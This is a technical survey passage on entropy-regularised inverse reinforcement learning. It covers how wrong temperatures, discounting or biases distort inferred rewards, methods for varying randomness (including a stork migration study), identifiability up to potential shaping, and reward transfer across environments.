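Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, describe how the assumed temperature α affects the spread of the inferred rewards. When α is low, arbitrarily small differences between rewards can explain the demonstrator's choices, and a prior pulls the rewards together, whereas a high α requires widely separated rewards. Vuorio and colleagues then rescale the inferred rewards to a known range, because their agent must weigh them against a separate cost of exploring. In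 their example, an agent faces two doors, with gold worth 10 behind one and a tiger worth −100 behind the other. Listening costs 1 and shows where the tiger is. Without discounting, listening first earns 9 and guessing earns −45 on average. If the inferred rewards for gold and tiger were 60 times too small while the cost of listening stayed at 1, guessing would look better.

### One wrong temperature, or several

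A wrong temperature is harmless if it is the same for all the data and the whole reward is inferred. Multiplying the reward and α by the same positive number also multiplies Q and V by that number, so the policy stays the same. An observer who assumes α = 0.5 when the true value is 1 recovers half the reward, which ranks policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this error is harmless under the soft-optimal model for every reward. This holds even if the true temperature depends on the reward, as long as a single value applies to the whole policy.

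Fixing part of the reward in advance removes this protection. On the three-by-three grid, the observer fixed the step penalty at 1, and lowering the assumed α from 1 to 0.1 changed the puddle penalty from 2.69 to 2.07. If the step penalty had been free to shrink to 0.1, a puddle penalty of 0.27 would have fitted, and the ratio would have stayed at 2.69. Constraint inference usually fixes the entire reward, so its results depend on the assumed temperature.

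Mixed temperatures do more harm. Suppose two people steer the robot. The first, at α = 1, gains 2 by avoiding puddles and does so 88% of the time. The second, at α = 0.2, gains only 1 by avoiding a noisy corridor but does so 99.3% of the time. The log-odds of avoidance are 2 and 5, so an observer who assumes α = 1 for both people concludes that noise matters two and a half times as much as puddles, when it matters half as much.

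The error is smaller if both people face both choices equally often and the observer pools their records. Together they then avoid puddles 94% of the time and noise 86% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.76 and 1.83. Puddles still correctly rank above noise, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. The same problems arise with a single person whose attention varies from place to place, because careful decisions look more important than careless ones.

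### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate's theorems on misspecification cover much more than the temperature. In their setting, an observer with unlimited data assumes one behavioural model and finds a reward that exactly reproduces the demonstrator's policy under that model, but the demonstrator follows a different one. Skalse and Abate ask which differences between the models leave the inferred reward good enough. Their weaker standard requires the inferred and true rewards to have the same optimal policies, and their stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

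| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None (the ranking is out of reach even without errors) |
| Soft-optimal | A wrong temperature, and some others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong temperature only |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that leave the best actions the most likely | A wrong temperature only |

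An observer who assumes the demonstrator is optimal treats every recorded action as a best action. With no allowance for error, the observer counts even a single mistake as a best action.

Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann-rational model works for a much wider range of demonstrators. Its most likely action in any state is a best action, so the observer can get the optimal policies right from the most frequent actions alone. The demonstrator's exact probabilities do not matter, as long as every action has a nonzero probability and the best actions have the highest.

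A soft-optimal policy lacks this property because the entropy bonus can make a worse action the most likely one. In the earlier example of an open area and a corridor, the demonstrator chose the region that was better by ordinary values, but the soft-optimal observer concluded that the other region was better. The Boltzmann-rational model would have identified the better region correctly. The soft-optimal model therefore ranks between the other two only under the weaker standard. When the full ranking matters, it tolerates exactly as much as the Boltzmann-rational model.

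If a demonstrator's temperature varies between states, no single temperature describes the policy, and the theorems then imply that the soft-optimal observer gets the ranking wrong for some rewards.

### Wrong discounting and wrong dynamics

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong probabilities for the next state in any environment where actions affect the next state. Suppose a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another reward in ten steps. The later reward must be worth 1/0.9¹⁰, or 2.87, but an observer who assumes γ = 0.95 infers 1.67. If a new task offers that reward and one worth 2, both immediately, the observer wrongly expects the demonstrator to choose the one worth 2.

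An observer who is wrong about the dynamics can also infer the wrong rewards. Suppose a demonstrator is indifferent between a sure 0 and an even chance of winning or losing 1. An observer who knows a win is worth 1, but believes the chance of winning is 60%, infers that a loss is worth −1.5. The demonstrator then looks averse to losses only because the observer has the wrong probabilities.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that nearly correct parameter values do not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2023. The paper measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank policies identically. However close the assumed discount factor or dynamics are to the truth, the difference can reach about 0.5, which means that the two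 rewards have almost nothing in common.

Potential shaping explains how such a small mistake can have such a large effect. An observer who assumes a discount factor g cannot distinguish a reward of zero from g·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, because every policy earns the same total from the second reward when g is the discount factor. If the true discount factor is γ, that reward splits into

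[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (g − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket has no effect on behaviour, but the last term favours states where (g − γ)Φ is high. Since nothing limits Φ, even a tiny g − γ can produce a strong false preference.

The 2024 paper also considers small errors in the observed policy, which any finite sample produces. A demonstrator at α = 1 choosing between two actions picks the first 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than the second, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. A change of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference, and if the two actions are the whole task, it reverses the entire ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in any model where the policy changes continuously with the reward.

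These are worst-case results over very large sets of rewards. The sets include rewards under which the demonstrator is almost indifferent, and rewards with a Φ too large for any practical feature set to allow. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove the bad cases. For instance, if only one transition has a non-zero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

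These errors are common. Skalse and Abate (2024), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to the immediate future, and that they often care about risk as well as average reward. A demonstrator who does either fits none of the three standard models, at any temperature.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

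Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much such habits distort an inferred reward. They used simulated demonstrators because researchers cannot choose a real person's biases and do not know that person's true reward. Each bias changed one part of the Bellman equation. A short-sighted demonstrator used a lower discount factor, while an optimist overestimated the probability of good outcomes. A demonstrator with an illusion of control acted as if random events were more predictable than they were. Other biases included hyperbolic discounting, loss aversion, and a tendency to value only the best moment of an experience.

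Chan and colleagues ran their main test on 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The observer saw trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps and computed the exact probability of each reward. They scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward. They repeated the analysis on a slippery grid and in a driving simulation.

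Treating a systematically biased demonstrator as merely noisy could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the data and keeping the prior. This is because the wrong model can make the observer confident in a wrong reward, and log loss penalises misplaced confidence heavily. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

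A known bias can even help. With enough data, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made inference more accurate than with a perfectly rational demonstrator. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who has to merge. A rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care about speed, so the observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake, while one who doesn't care about it stays in lane. Moderate randomness is informative for a similar reason, because the frequency of a mistake indicates how much reward it loses, and a perfectly optimal demonstrator makes no mistakes to learn from.

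The noisy model in these experiments was Boltzmann-rational, with no entropy bonus in its values, so the results do not directly measure the error of the soft-optimal model. But there is little reason to expect the soft-optimal model to do better, since an entropy bonus does not represent short-sightedness or optimism.

When the list of possible rewards is fixed, as it was here, a high temperature α makes every reward predict nearly random behaviour, so the data have less influence and the observer's beliefs stay close to the prior. An observer who suspects an unknown bias can assume a high α to guard against overconfidence, but will then learn less from demonstrators who fit the model.

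### Letting the randomness vary between states

If the demonstrator's randomness varies, the observer can try to estimate it together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018, as Skalse and Abate's longer article describes, that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that infers both the reward and the behavioural model from one record and prefers the simplest combination. Practical methods therefore keep the soft-optimal model and estimate only its temperature.

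*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Jaillet, 2022) replaces α in the soft Bellman equations with the same state weights μ(s) that Mai and colleagues used to discount overlapping taxi routes. Its likelihood-based algorithm first fits the reward with equal weights, then adjusts the reward and the weights together.

They tested it on a simulated 32-by-32 grid with randomly placed objects, where they could measure the learned policy's performance under the known true reward. The weighted versions clearly outperformed the ordinary ones with 16 or fewer demonstrations of eight steps each, but only slightly with more data.

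Bui and colleagues also added the weights to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In one test, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot and used it to retrain the robot with its two front legs disabled. With the weights, the average true reward over five runs rose from 112 to 298. In a maze with a relocated wall, the best version of the method scored about the same with and without weights (−8.8 and −8.9). On a walking task, the weights raised the score from 158 to 1,562, but the reported spread was 945. Many of these results favour the weighted method, but better performance does not show that the estimated weights match the demonstrator's randomness.

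In fact, the weights can be completely arbitrary if the reward is unrestricted. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, choose any positive weights, and set

r(s,a) = μ(s) log π(a|s).

With V = 0 everywhere, the soft Bellman equations hold and the resulting policy is π. Every choice of weights therefore fits the demonstrations perfectly when paired with its own reward. The observer can separate μ from the reward only by assuming that states have something in common. For example, if a minute's delay carries the same penalty on every road, but drivers respond to it more consistently on some roads than on others, the difference has to come from μ.

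### Letting the randomness vary between people

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume instead that the observer knows who produced each trajectory. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i a precision βᵢ, which is an inverse temperature, and a personal bias εᵢ in the reward weights. The demonstrator then acts on the weights θ + εᵢ, where θ is the true reward that all of them share. The gradient for θ is

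Σ βᵢ (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ),

where f̃ᵢ is demonstrator i's average feature totals and f̄ᵢ is the model's prediction for that person. Precise demonstrators thus have more influence on the shared reward. The method raises βᵢ when the demonstrator earns more than the model predicts under the estimated personal reward, and lowers it when the demonstrator earns less.

For the two people who steered the robot, the labels help if both people face both choices. The first person's log-odds are then 2 for puddles and 1 for noise, and the second person's are 10 and 5. Either person's record gives the correct ratio of 2 to 1, which pooling had reduced to 1.5. The labels do not help if the first person only ever meets puddles and the second only noise. The observer then has log-odds of 2 and 5, which any pair of positive gaps can explain with suitable temperatures. An observer can compare demonstrators' precision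 only if the demonstrators have some choices in common.

The personal biases create another ambiguity. Each person's behaviour depends only on the product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), so the observer can add any vector to θ and subtract it from every εᵢ without changing any prediction. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the true θ is therefore not the only maximiser of the likelihood. The observer must limit the biases somehow, such as by penalising large ones or assuming that they average to zero. Even if the observer assumes a zero average, a bias shared by all the demonstrators will end up in the inferred reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani report that IRLEED performed well against other methods on simulated and human demonstrations, including tasks with continuous states and actions.

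### Unlabelled demonstrators and migrating storks

TRAIL-IRL, the method of Zhu and colleagues, can be used without knowing who produced which trajectory. It assumes K types of reward and H temperatures, and assigns each trajectory to one of the K × H combinations. Fitting alternates between estimating how likely each trajectory is to belong to each combination and updating the rewards, temperatures and proportions. Zhu and colleagues separate the rewards from the temperatures by making the weighted average reward over actions zero in every state and scaling each reward to a total size of 1.

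This scaling is a convention. If two birds want the same things but one wants them twice as strongly, TRAIL-IRL assigns both the same reward and gives the bird with stronger preferences half the temperature, because trajectories alone don't show whether a bird has stronger preferences or chooses more consistently.

Zhu and colleagues tested TRAIL-IRL on a simulated grid with 80 cells and nine actions. They compared it with a single-temperature mixture that had the same number of components, and repeated each experiment 50 times. With two rewards, two temperatures and trajectories of 1,000 actions, TRAIL-IRL assigned a typical new trajectory about nine times the probability that the single-temperature model assigned. It also recovered the rewards and the groups more accurately. A standard criterion that penalises extra parameters selected the correct K and H in 90–100% of runs.

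The comparison favours TRAIL-IRL in two ways. The simulated demonstrators followed its model exactly, and the competing single-temperature mixture had to give all rewards the same size. If the mixture could scale its rewards freely, it could reproduce every TRAIL-IRL model by using each reward divided by each temperature. TRAIL-IRL's real contribution is that it can identify groups that share a preference and differ only in consistency.

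Zhu and colleagues applied the method mainly to white storks on their autumn migration. The data cover 79 birds and 140 bird-years, each running from August to October. They divided the migration corridor into 7,893 cells, each 20 km across, and described each day's movement as one of eight directions or staying put. The model with four rewards and three temperatures (0.54, 0.80 and 1.05) scored best on the selection criterion. The best single-temperature model scored 179 points worse, a very large difference on this scale. The model with three rewards and three temperatures scored only 1.75 points worse, so the evidence that consistency varies is much stronger than the evidence for a fourth reward.

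Two of the inferred preferences fit what ornithologists know about storks. The group that flew southwest had an average age of 0.17 years, and the group that stayed in the north had an average age of 2.4 years. Each additional year of age raised the probability of belonging to the northern group by 10.8 percentage points.

The temperatures are harder to interpret. Birds with higher temperatures flew less directly but tended to be further ahead along the route. Zhu and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which the leading birds of a flock searched for rising air and the followers copied them. If that explanation is correct, some of the apparent randomness was purposeful. The reward's five features described only position and staying put, so a bird that changed course to find an updraft would have looked inconsistent. A high fitted temperature can therefore mean either that the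 demonstrator is careless or that the reward leaves out something the demonstrator wants.

The groups also overlap less than the model's design suggests. All six bird-years assigned to the group that flew furthest south had the highest temperature, as did 40 of the 45 in another group. Temperature varied so little among those birds that its effect is hard to separate from that of the preference. Zhu and colleagues prove that sufficiently long trajectories determine the rewards and temperatures, but for a model of this size their guarantee requires about 189,000 steps per trajectory, and the storks' trajectories averaged 74. That length is sufficient rather than necessary, and the simulations often succeeded with shorter trajectories, but the theorem does not support the stork estimates.

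### Tasks that need precise actions

On small problems, an observer can solve the soft Bellman equations exactly. Deep methods instead train a policy on the current reward, often with an entropy bonus, and compare its behaviour with the demonstrator's before each reward update. If the entropy bonus leads training to the wrong policy, the comparison is wrong too.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows how this can happen. In its smallest example, an agent chooses between two states and then picks a number from −1 to 1. In the good state, numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. An agent that maximises reward goes to the good state and picks a number near zero.

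With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, however, going to the bad state has a higher soft value (−0.304) than going to the good state (−0.603). The reward is 2 higher in the good state, but the bad state allows a range of actions ten times as wide, which adds log 10, or 2.3, to the entropy. The good state has the higher soft value only if α is below about 0.87. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus, learned to go to the bad state, whereas proximal policy optimisation, which Zhang and colleagues ran without a bonus, learned to go to the good one.

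In the same example, suppose a demonstrator goes to the good state 99 times in 100, and an observer knows the penalties but not the reward for success. At α = 1, the observer infers a reward of about 5.9 instead of 1. Most of the excess comes from the demonstrator's consistency, and 2.3 of it compensates for the lost entropy.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any task, adding certain states leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the entropy-maximising policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task. This problem comes from the objective, so longer training or better exploration would not remove it.

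Zhang and colleagues also compared soft actor-critic with an algorithm that has no entropy bonus on six control tasks. Soft actor-critic did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor with realistic dynamics and controlling a four-legged robot. All three tasks require precise actions at critical moments. A mistake leads to states where many actions are about equally bad, and the entropy bonus makes those states attractive. Soft actor-critic did better on the other three tasks, including a hopping robot and a route around a wall, because the additional exploration helped it escape poor solutions. Automatically tuning a single temperature improved its performance on some of the difficult tasks, but it still did not beat the algorithm without a bonus. Performance on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks improved when Zhang and colleagues switched the bonus off only where it strongly changed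 the estimated values. They do not propose this as a practical algorithm, because checking the values so widely is unrealistic in large problems.

All these experiments used known rewards, so they show that the inner step can fail but not how much that failure would change an inferred reward. Lowering the temperature α may not solve the problem in an inverse method, because a reward that is free to adjust shrinks in proportion and the policy stays the same. Modelling a demonstrator who is precise at critical moments and relaxed elsewhere requires a temperature that varies between states, and estimating one requires the assumptions about shared rewards that weighted entropy depends on.

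## Reading the recovered reward: what stays ambiguous and what transfers

Even a perfect fit leaves the reward ambiguous. Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the observer has chosen the right entropy and temperature α, and there is enough data to know the policy exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible in this case. All of these rewards give the same predictions in the environment where the observer watched the demonstrator, but they can give opposite predictions in a new one.

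People often infer a reward in order to use it in a new environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) mentions a tax on financial transactions. The tax's effect depends on what investors want from trading, and a record of how they traded without the tax is not enough to determine what they want.

### Every reward that fits

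The soft Bellman equations imply that α log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s). Solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Any reward that fits the policy must have this form, with its own soft value as V. The converse also holds: the observer can replace V with any function v of the state and still get a reward that fits. For a reward defined in this way, r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] equals α log π(a|s) + v(s), so the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is

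α log Σ exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)/α) = v(s) + α log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to 1. The function v therefore solves the soft Bellman equations. They have only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the soft value of this reward and π is its soft-optimal policy.

Cao and colleagues note that with n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The n missing numbers are the values v(s). On a grid with 36 cells and four actions, even unlimited data would supply only 108 of the 144 numbers.

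Two rewards that fit the same policy differ only by potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to economics, in 2002 work by Magnac and Thesmar on models of repeated discrete choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where the two rewards can also differ arbitrarily on state-action pairs that never occur.

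Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward α log π(a|s), the kind that earlier made any choice of state weights fit. This reward fits perfectly but only copies the behaviour. Its soft values are zero whatever the actions lead to, so an agent trained on it repeats the policy π in every environment.

### The part that comes from the assumption

An observer who assumes strict optimality has far more rewards to choose from. If the demonstrator always takes one particular action in each state, the rewards that fit are

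r(s,a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − δ(s,a),

where δ is zero for the action taken and any non-negative number for the others. Besides the n free values, there are now n(k − 1) gaps between actions, and the observer knows only that none of them is negative.

The entropy model determines the gaps in value between actions from their log-odds. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with one state and two actions worth 0 and 2. At α = 1, a soft-optimal demonstrator picks the better action 88% of the time, and the log-odds equal the gap of 2. With a penalty on squared probabilities instead of the entropy bonus, the demonstrator always picks the better action, so any gap of 1 or more is consistent with its behaviour.

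The precision comes from the behavioural assumption. If the demonstrator picks the worse action 12% of the time because of attention lapses unrelated to reward, the true gap could be any positive number, but an observer who assumes soft optimality would still infer a gap of 2.

A constraint can widen the set of possible rewards again, even for a soft-optimal demonstrator. Suppose the true reward gap between two actions is 2, but a rule limits the better action to 75% of choices. The demonstrator then chooses it exactly 75% of the time. An observer who knows the rule can conclude only that the gap is at least log 3, or about 1.10, while an observer who doesn't know it wrongly infers that the gap is exactly log 3.

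### Two rewards with opposite predictions

Suppose a robot starts in state s0, where going left leads to x and going right leads to y. It stays in x or y for ever and has only one action there. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the demonstrator goes left half the time. The observer sets v(s0) = log 2 and v(x) = 0, and considers two possibilities for v(y), 0 and 10. The formula gives these rewards:

| | Going left | Going right | Each step in x | Each step in y |
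|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(y) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v(y) = 10 | 0 | −9 | 0 | 1 |

Under the first reward, the robot has no preferences. Under the second, it prefers y, where it receives 1 per step for a discounted total of 10, but going right carries a penalty of 9. Since y is one step away, its value at s0 is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the penalty. Both rewards predict a 50/50 split, so no amount of data from this environment can distinguish them.

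If the destinations are swapped, so that left leads to y and right leads to x, the first reward still predicts 50/50. Under the second, going left has a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 9, while going right has a reward of −9 and leads to a state worth 0. Left is better by 18, so the predicted odds in its favour are about 66 million to 1.

One of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. If the first reward is true and the observer trains an agent on the second, the agent always goes left and loses only the entropy bonus of 0.69. If the second reward is true and the observer trains it on the first, the agent goes right half the time and loses about 8.3.

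The prediction also depends on whether the observer assigns the penalty of 9 to going right or to entering y. If the penalty is for entering y, it moves with y when the destinations change, and the second reward again gives a 50/50 prediction. Cao and colleagues note that shaping written in terms of the actual next state leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. But in the original layout, going right always means entering y, so the observer cannot tell from the demonstrations which of the two is penalised.

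### Adding environments, discount factors or deadlines

Watching the same demonstrator in the swapped layout would settle the question, because the two rewards predict different behaviour there. Cao and colleagues prove a general version. The reward formula must hold in both environments, with a separate value function for each. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for every state and action:

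α log [π₁(a|s) / π₂(a|s)] = v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] − v₁(s) + γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)].

The observer knows the left side but not the 2n values on the right. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward changes no policy in this setting. If no others remain, the observer can recover the reward up to that constant.

Rolland and colleagues turn this into a condition that a computer can check. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ contain the transition probabilities for that action. They then stack the results for all actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1.

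The small example fails this test even with both layouts, since the rank is 4 and the condition requires 5. The two layouts can be used to tell whether the robot prefers x or y, but not whether it gets a bonus for being in s0, because it is there exactly once whatever it does. That bonus would affect behaviour only in an environment where the robot could stay in s0 or return to it.

Two discount factors can replace two environments. With γ = 0.5, the reward of 1 per step in y is worth only 1 at s0. A demonstrator with the second reward would lose 9 to get it, and so would go left with odds of about 3,000 to 1. For a fixed environment, the condition of Rolland and colleagues amounts to requiring that no non-constant function of the state have the same expected next value under every action.

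The observer must also know both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the observer assumes the wrong values, the set of rewards that fit may not contain the true one. In its experiments with many demonstrators, only a few combinations of discount factors allowed any reward to fit every demonstrator, which gives the observer a way to detect wrong values.

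A deadline can help identify the reward in a similar way. In the example, losing 9 to reach y is worthwhile only if the robot has many steps left to collect the reward there, so a demonstrator with the second reward would go right less often as the deadline approached. Cao and colleagues prove that such changes can identify a reward that stays constant over time if the observer knows the reward at the deadline and the actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits.

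Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the demonstrator is observed in. If the weather is part of the state and nothing the demonstrator does affects it, we cannot tell from behaviour whether the demonstrator enjoys sunshine for its own sake. Rolland and colleagues prove this for every variable that evolves independently of the actions and the other variables. The missing information is harmless as long as actions don't affect the weather in the new environment either. They also give a separate condition under which a reward recovered from two environments yields the right policy in a third without being fully identified.

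### Restricting the reward

The observer can also rule out some rewards in advance. If it assumes that the reward depends only on the state, going right cannot carry its own penalty, so a 50/50 split implies that x and y are equally good. The observer therefore predicts a 50/50 split after the swap too.

Cao and colleagues show that the data can sometimes refute this restriction. A state-only reward fits only if a single function v satisfies

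α log [π(a|s) / π(a₀|s)] = γ(E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,a₀])

for every state s and action a, where a₀ is a fixed reference action. With many actions there are far more equations than unknowns, and most policies will violate some of them. With only two actions there may be no such check. In the example, one equation has to determine the difference between v(x) and v(y), and it always has a solution. If the true reward includes a cost for going right, the observer will get a wrong answer without any warning.

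Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested restrictions on the reward in a 36-cell grid in 2023. The true reward was 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere, and two rules limited how often the demonstrator could enter certain areas. The observer knew the demonstrator's exact visit frequencies. The reward could be identified when it had one weight for each of the 20 boundary cells, but not when it had one for each of the 36 cells. They then lifted the rules and measured the loss per step from using each recovered reward, including lost entropy.

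| Recovered reward | Loss with the rules in force | Loss after lifting the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weights, rules modelled | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 36 weights, rules modelled | practically 0 | 0.0017 |
| 20 weights, rules ignored | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 36 weights, rules ignored | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Among the observers that ignored the rules, the one with more weights fitted the original behaviour ten times better but transferred twice as badly. The extra weights let the reward reproduce the effect of the rules, which led to errors once the rules were gone. A good fit in the original environment is therefore weak evidence that a reward will transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that transfer to all nearby dynamics and arbitrary limits requires recovering the true reward up to a constant.

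### Transfer with finite data

The rank condition either holds or fails, but finding that it holds can be misleading when the policies are only estimates. Cao and colleagues had already warned that the linear equations must be well conditioned to keep small errors in the policies from becoming large errors in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how bad the problem can be.

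Their example has two states, one that earns 1 per step and one that earns nothing. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. But when β is tiny, the demonstrator acts almost at random in both environments, and the exact opposite of the true reward fits almost as well as the true reward. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent trained on the opposite reward loses about 4.81 in total discounted value.

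To measure how different two environments are, they use the angle between the two sets of shaping terms. The smallest such angle is always zero, because both sets contain the constants, so the second-smallest angle θ is the one that counts. If the recovered reward makes both demonstrators suboptimal by at most ε̂, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2)),

where C depends on the task and the regulariser. Reducing θ from 90 to 10 degrees makes this bound 66 times larger, and reducing it to 1 degree makes it about 6,600 times larger.

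The bound is too loose to use as a forecast. With the usual entropy bonus, it contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)α)), where R is the largest absolute reward. For R = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, that factor alone is about 485 million. The factor grows as the temperature α falls, because a nearly deterministic demonstrator rarely shows how much worse the other actions are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present the result as a sufficient condition for the worst case. They also prove that a reward from a single environment transfers approximately to other environments if the largest angle between them is small.

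Their experiments support the role of the angle. Two simulated demonstrators crossed a grid, one in a northerly wind and one in an easterly wind. The wind pushed them one cell further with a probability between 1% and 100%, and stronger wind made the two environments more different. The researchers recovered rewards from 1,000 to a million demonstrations, then tested them in a southerly wind and in a windless grid with rearranged actions. Stronger wind during training brought the recovered reward closer to the true one and improved transfer to both test environments.

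### Choosing where to watch

If demonstrations are hard to collect, the observer should collect them where they are most informative. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the observer choose the environment for each demonstration. The algorithm first goes through all the available environments in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information about parts of the reward that remain uncertain.

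They prove that the loss in a new environment has two components. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations cannot reduce it.

In one experiment, the researchers generated random environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new ones. The environments differed from one another to a similar degree in some sets and unevenly in others.

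| Method | Worst loss × 100, similar differences | Worst loss × 100, uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Copying the actions seen in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

A reward recovered from one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions. A reward need not transfer better than a policy, although the usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning is that it does. The reward formula shows why, since one of the rewards that fit is itself a copy of the policy, and others can be worse than a copy, as the swapped destinations illustrate.

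Active choice also worked well in a set of 100 random mazes, where it did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal demonstrator who cannot reach a goal moves completely at random, which shows that all the reachable cells have the same reward.

This last result depends heavily on the behavioural model. The simulated demonstrators followed it exactly, and the observer knew their temperature. A person in a maze with no way out might stand still or search along the walls, and the observer would mistake that for a preference. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to demonstrators who deviate from the model, but with an additional error proportional to how suboptimal those demonstrators are.

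### Picking one reward from the set

When only one environment is available, the observer can still report a single reward by adding a rule for choosing v. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the v that minimises the average squared reward,

E[(α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)])²],

where the outer average is over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits in the long run. This least-squares problem has exactly one solution. Belomestny and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches it as the record grows, at a rate that depends on how complex the policy is and how quickly the demonstrator's behaviour forgets its starting point.

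The estimate converges to the smallest reward that fits, which may not be the demonstrator's. In the example with x and y, a reward of zero everywhere fits the 50/50 split and is the smallest possible, so it solves the least-squares problem. If the demonstrator actually likes y and dislikes going right, more data makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer. Belomestny and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion selects one representative of the rewards that fit and does not remove the ambiguity.

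The selected reward also depends on where the observer watches. After the swap, a demonstrator who likes y and dislikes going right goes left almost every time. A reward of zero no longer fits, so the same rule returns a different reward even though the demonstrator's preferences have not changed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proposes another normalisation that selects a unique reward.

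Such a rule helps compare estimates from the same environment, where the choice of v does not affect the predictions. It helps with transfer only if it describes the true reward. In the 2023 grid experiments of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, limiting the sum of the absolute weights recovered the reward much more accurately than limiting the sum of their squares. The first limit favours rewards that are zero in most cells, and the true reward was zero in all but two.

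### When the features miss a habit

So far, every candidate reward has reproduced the demonstrator's policy, but if the features leave something out, even the best candidate may not reproduce it. Suppose a demonstrator walks around an obstacle 20 times and always passes it on the left. The features record the route's length and its distance from the obstacle, but not the side. The left and right routes are mirror images, so their feature totals are equal, and the fitted policy passes on each side half the time whatever the weights.

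The fitting procedure doesn't detect the problem because the feature averages match. The likelihood does show it, since the model gives 20 passes on the left a probability of at most one in a million, while a model that recorded the side could give them a probability close to one.

An even split is reasonably cautious if the demonstrator does not care which side they take. People often repeat a route out of habit, or because they happened to start on that side. An agent that learns "always pass on the left" from such routes would take a needless detour, or stop, when something blocks the left.

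The same split is an error if the demonstrator has a reason to keep left, such as a cable on the floor to the right or a local convention. An agent with the fitted policy would then pass on the wrong side on half its trips. Removing the randomness afterwards does not help, because an agent that maximises the recovered reward without an entropy bonus is indifferent between the sides and may pass on the right every time.

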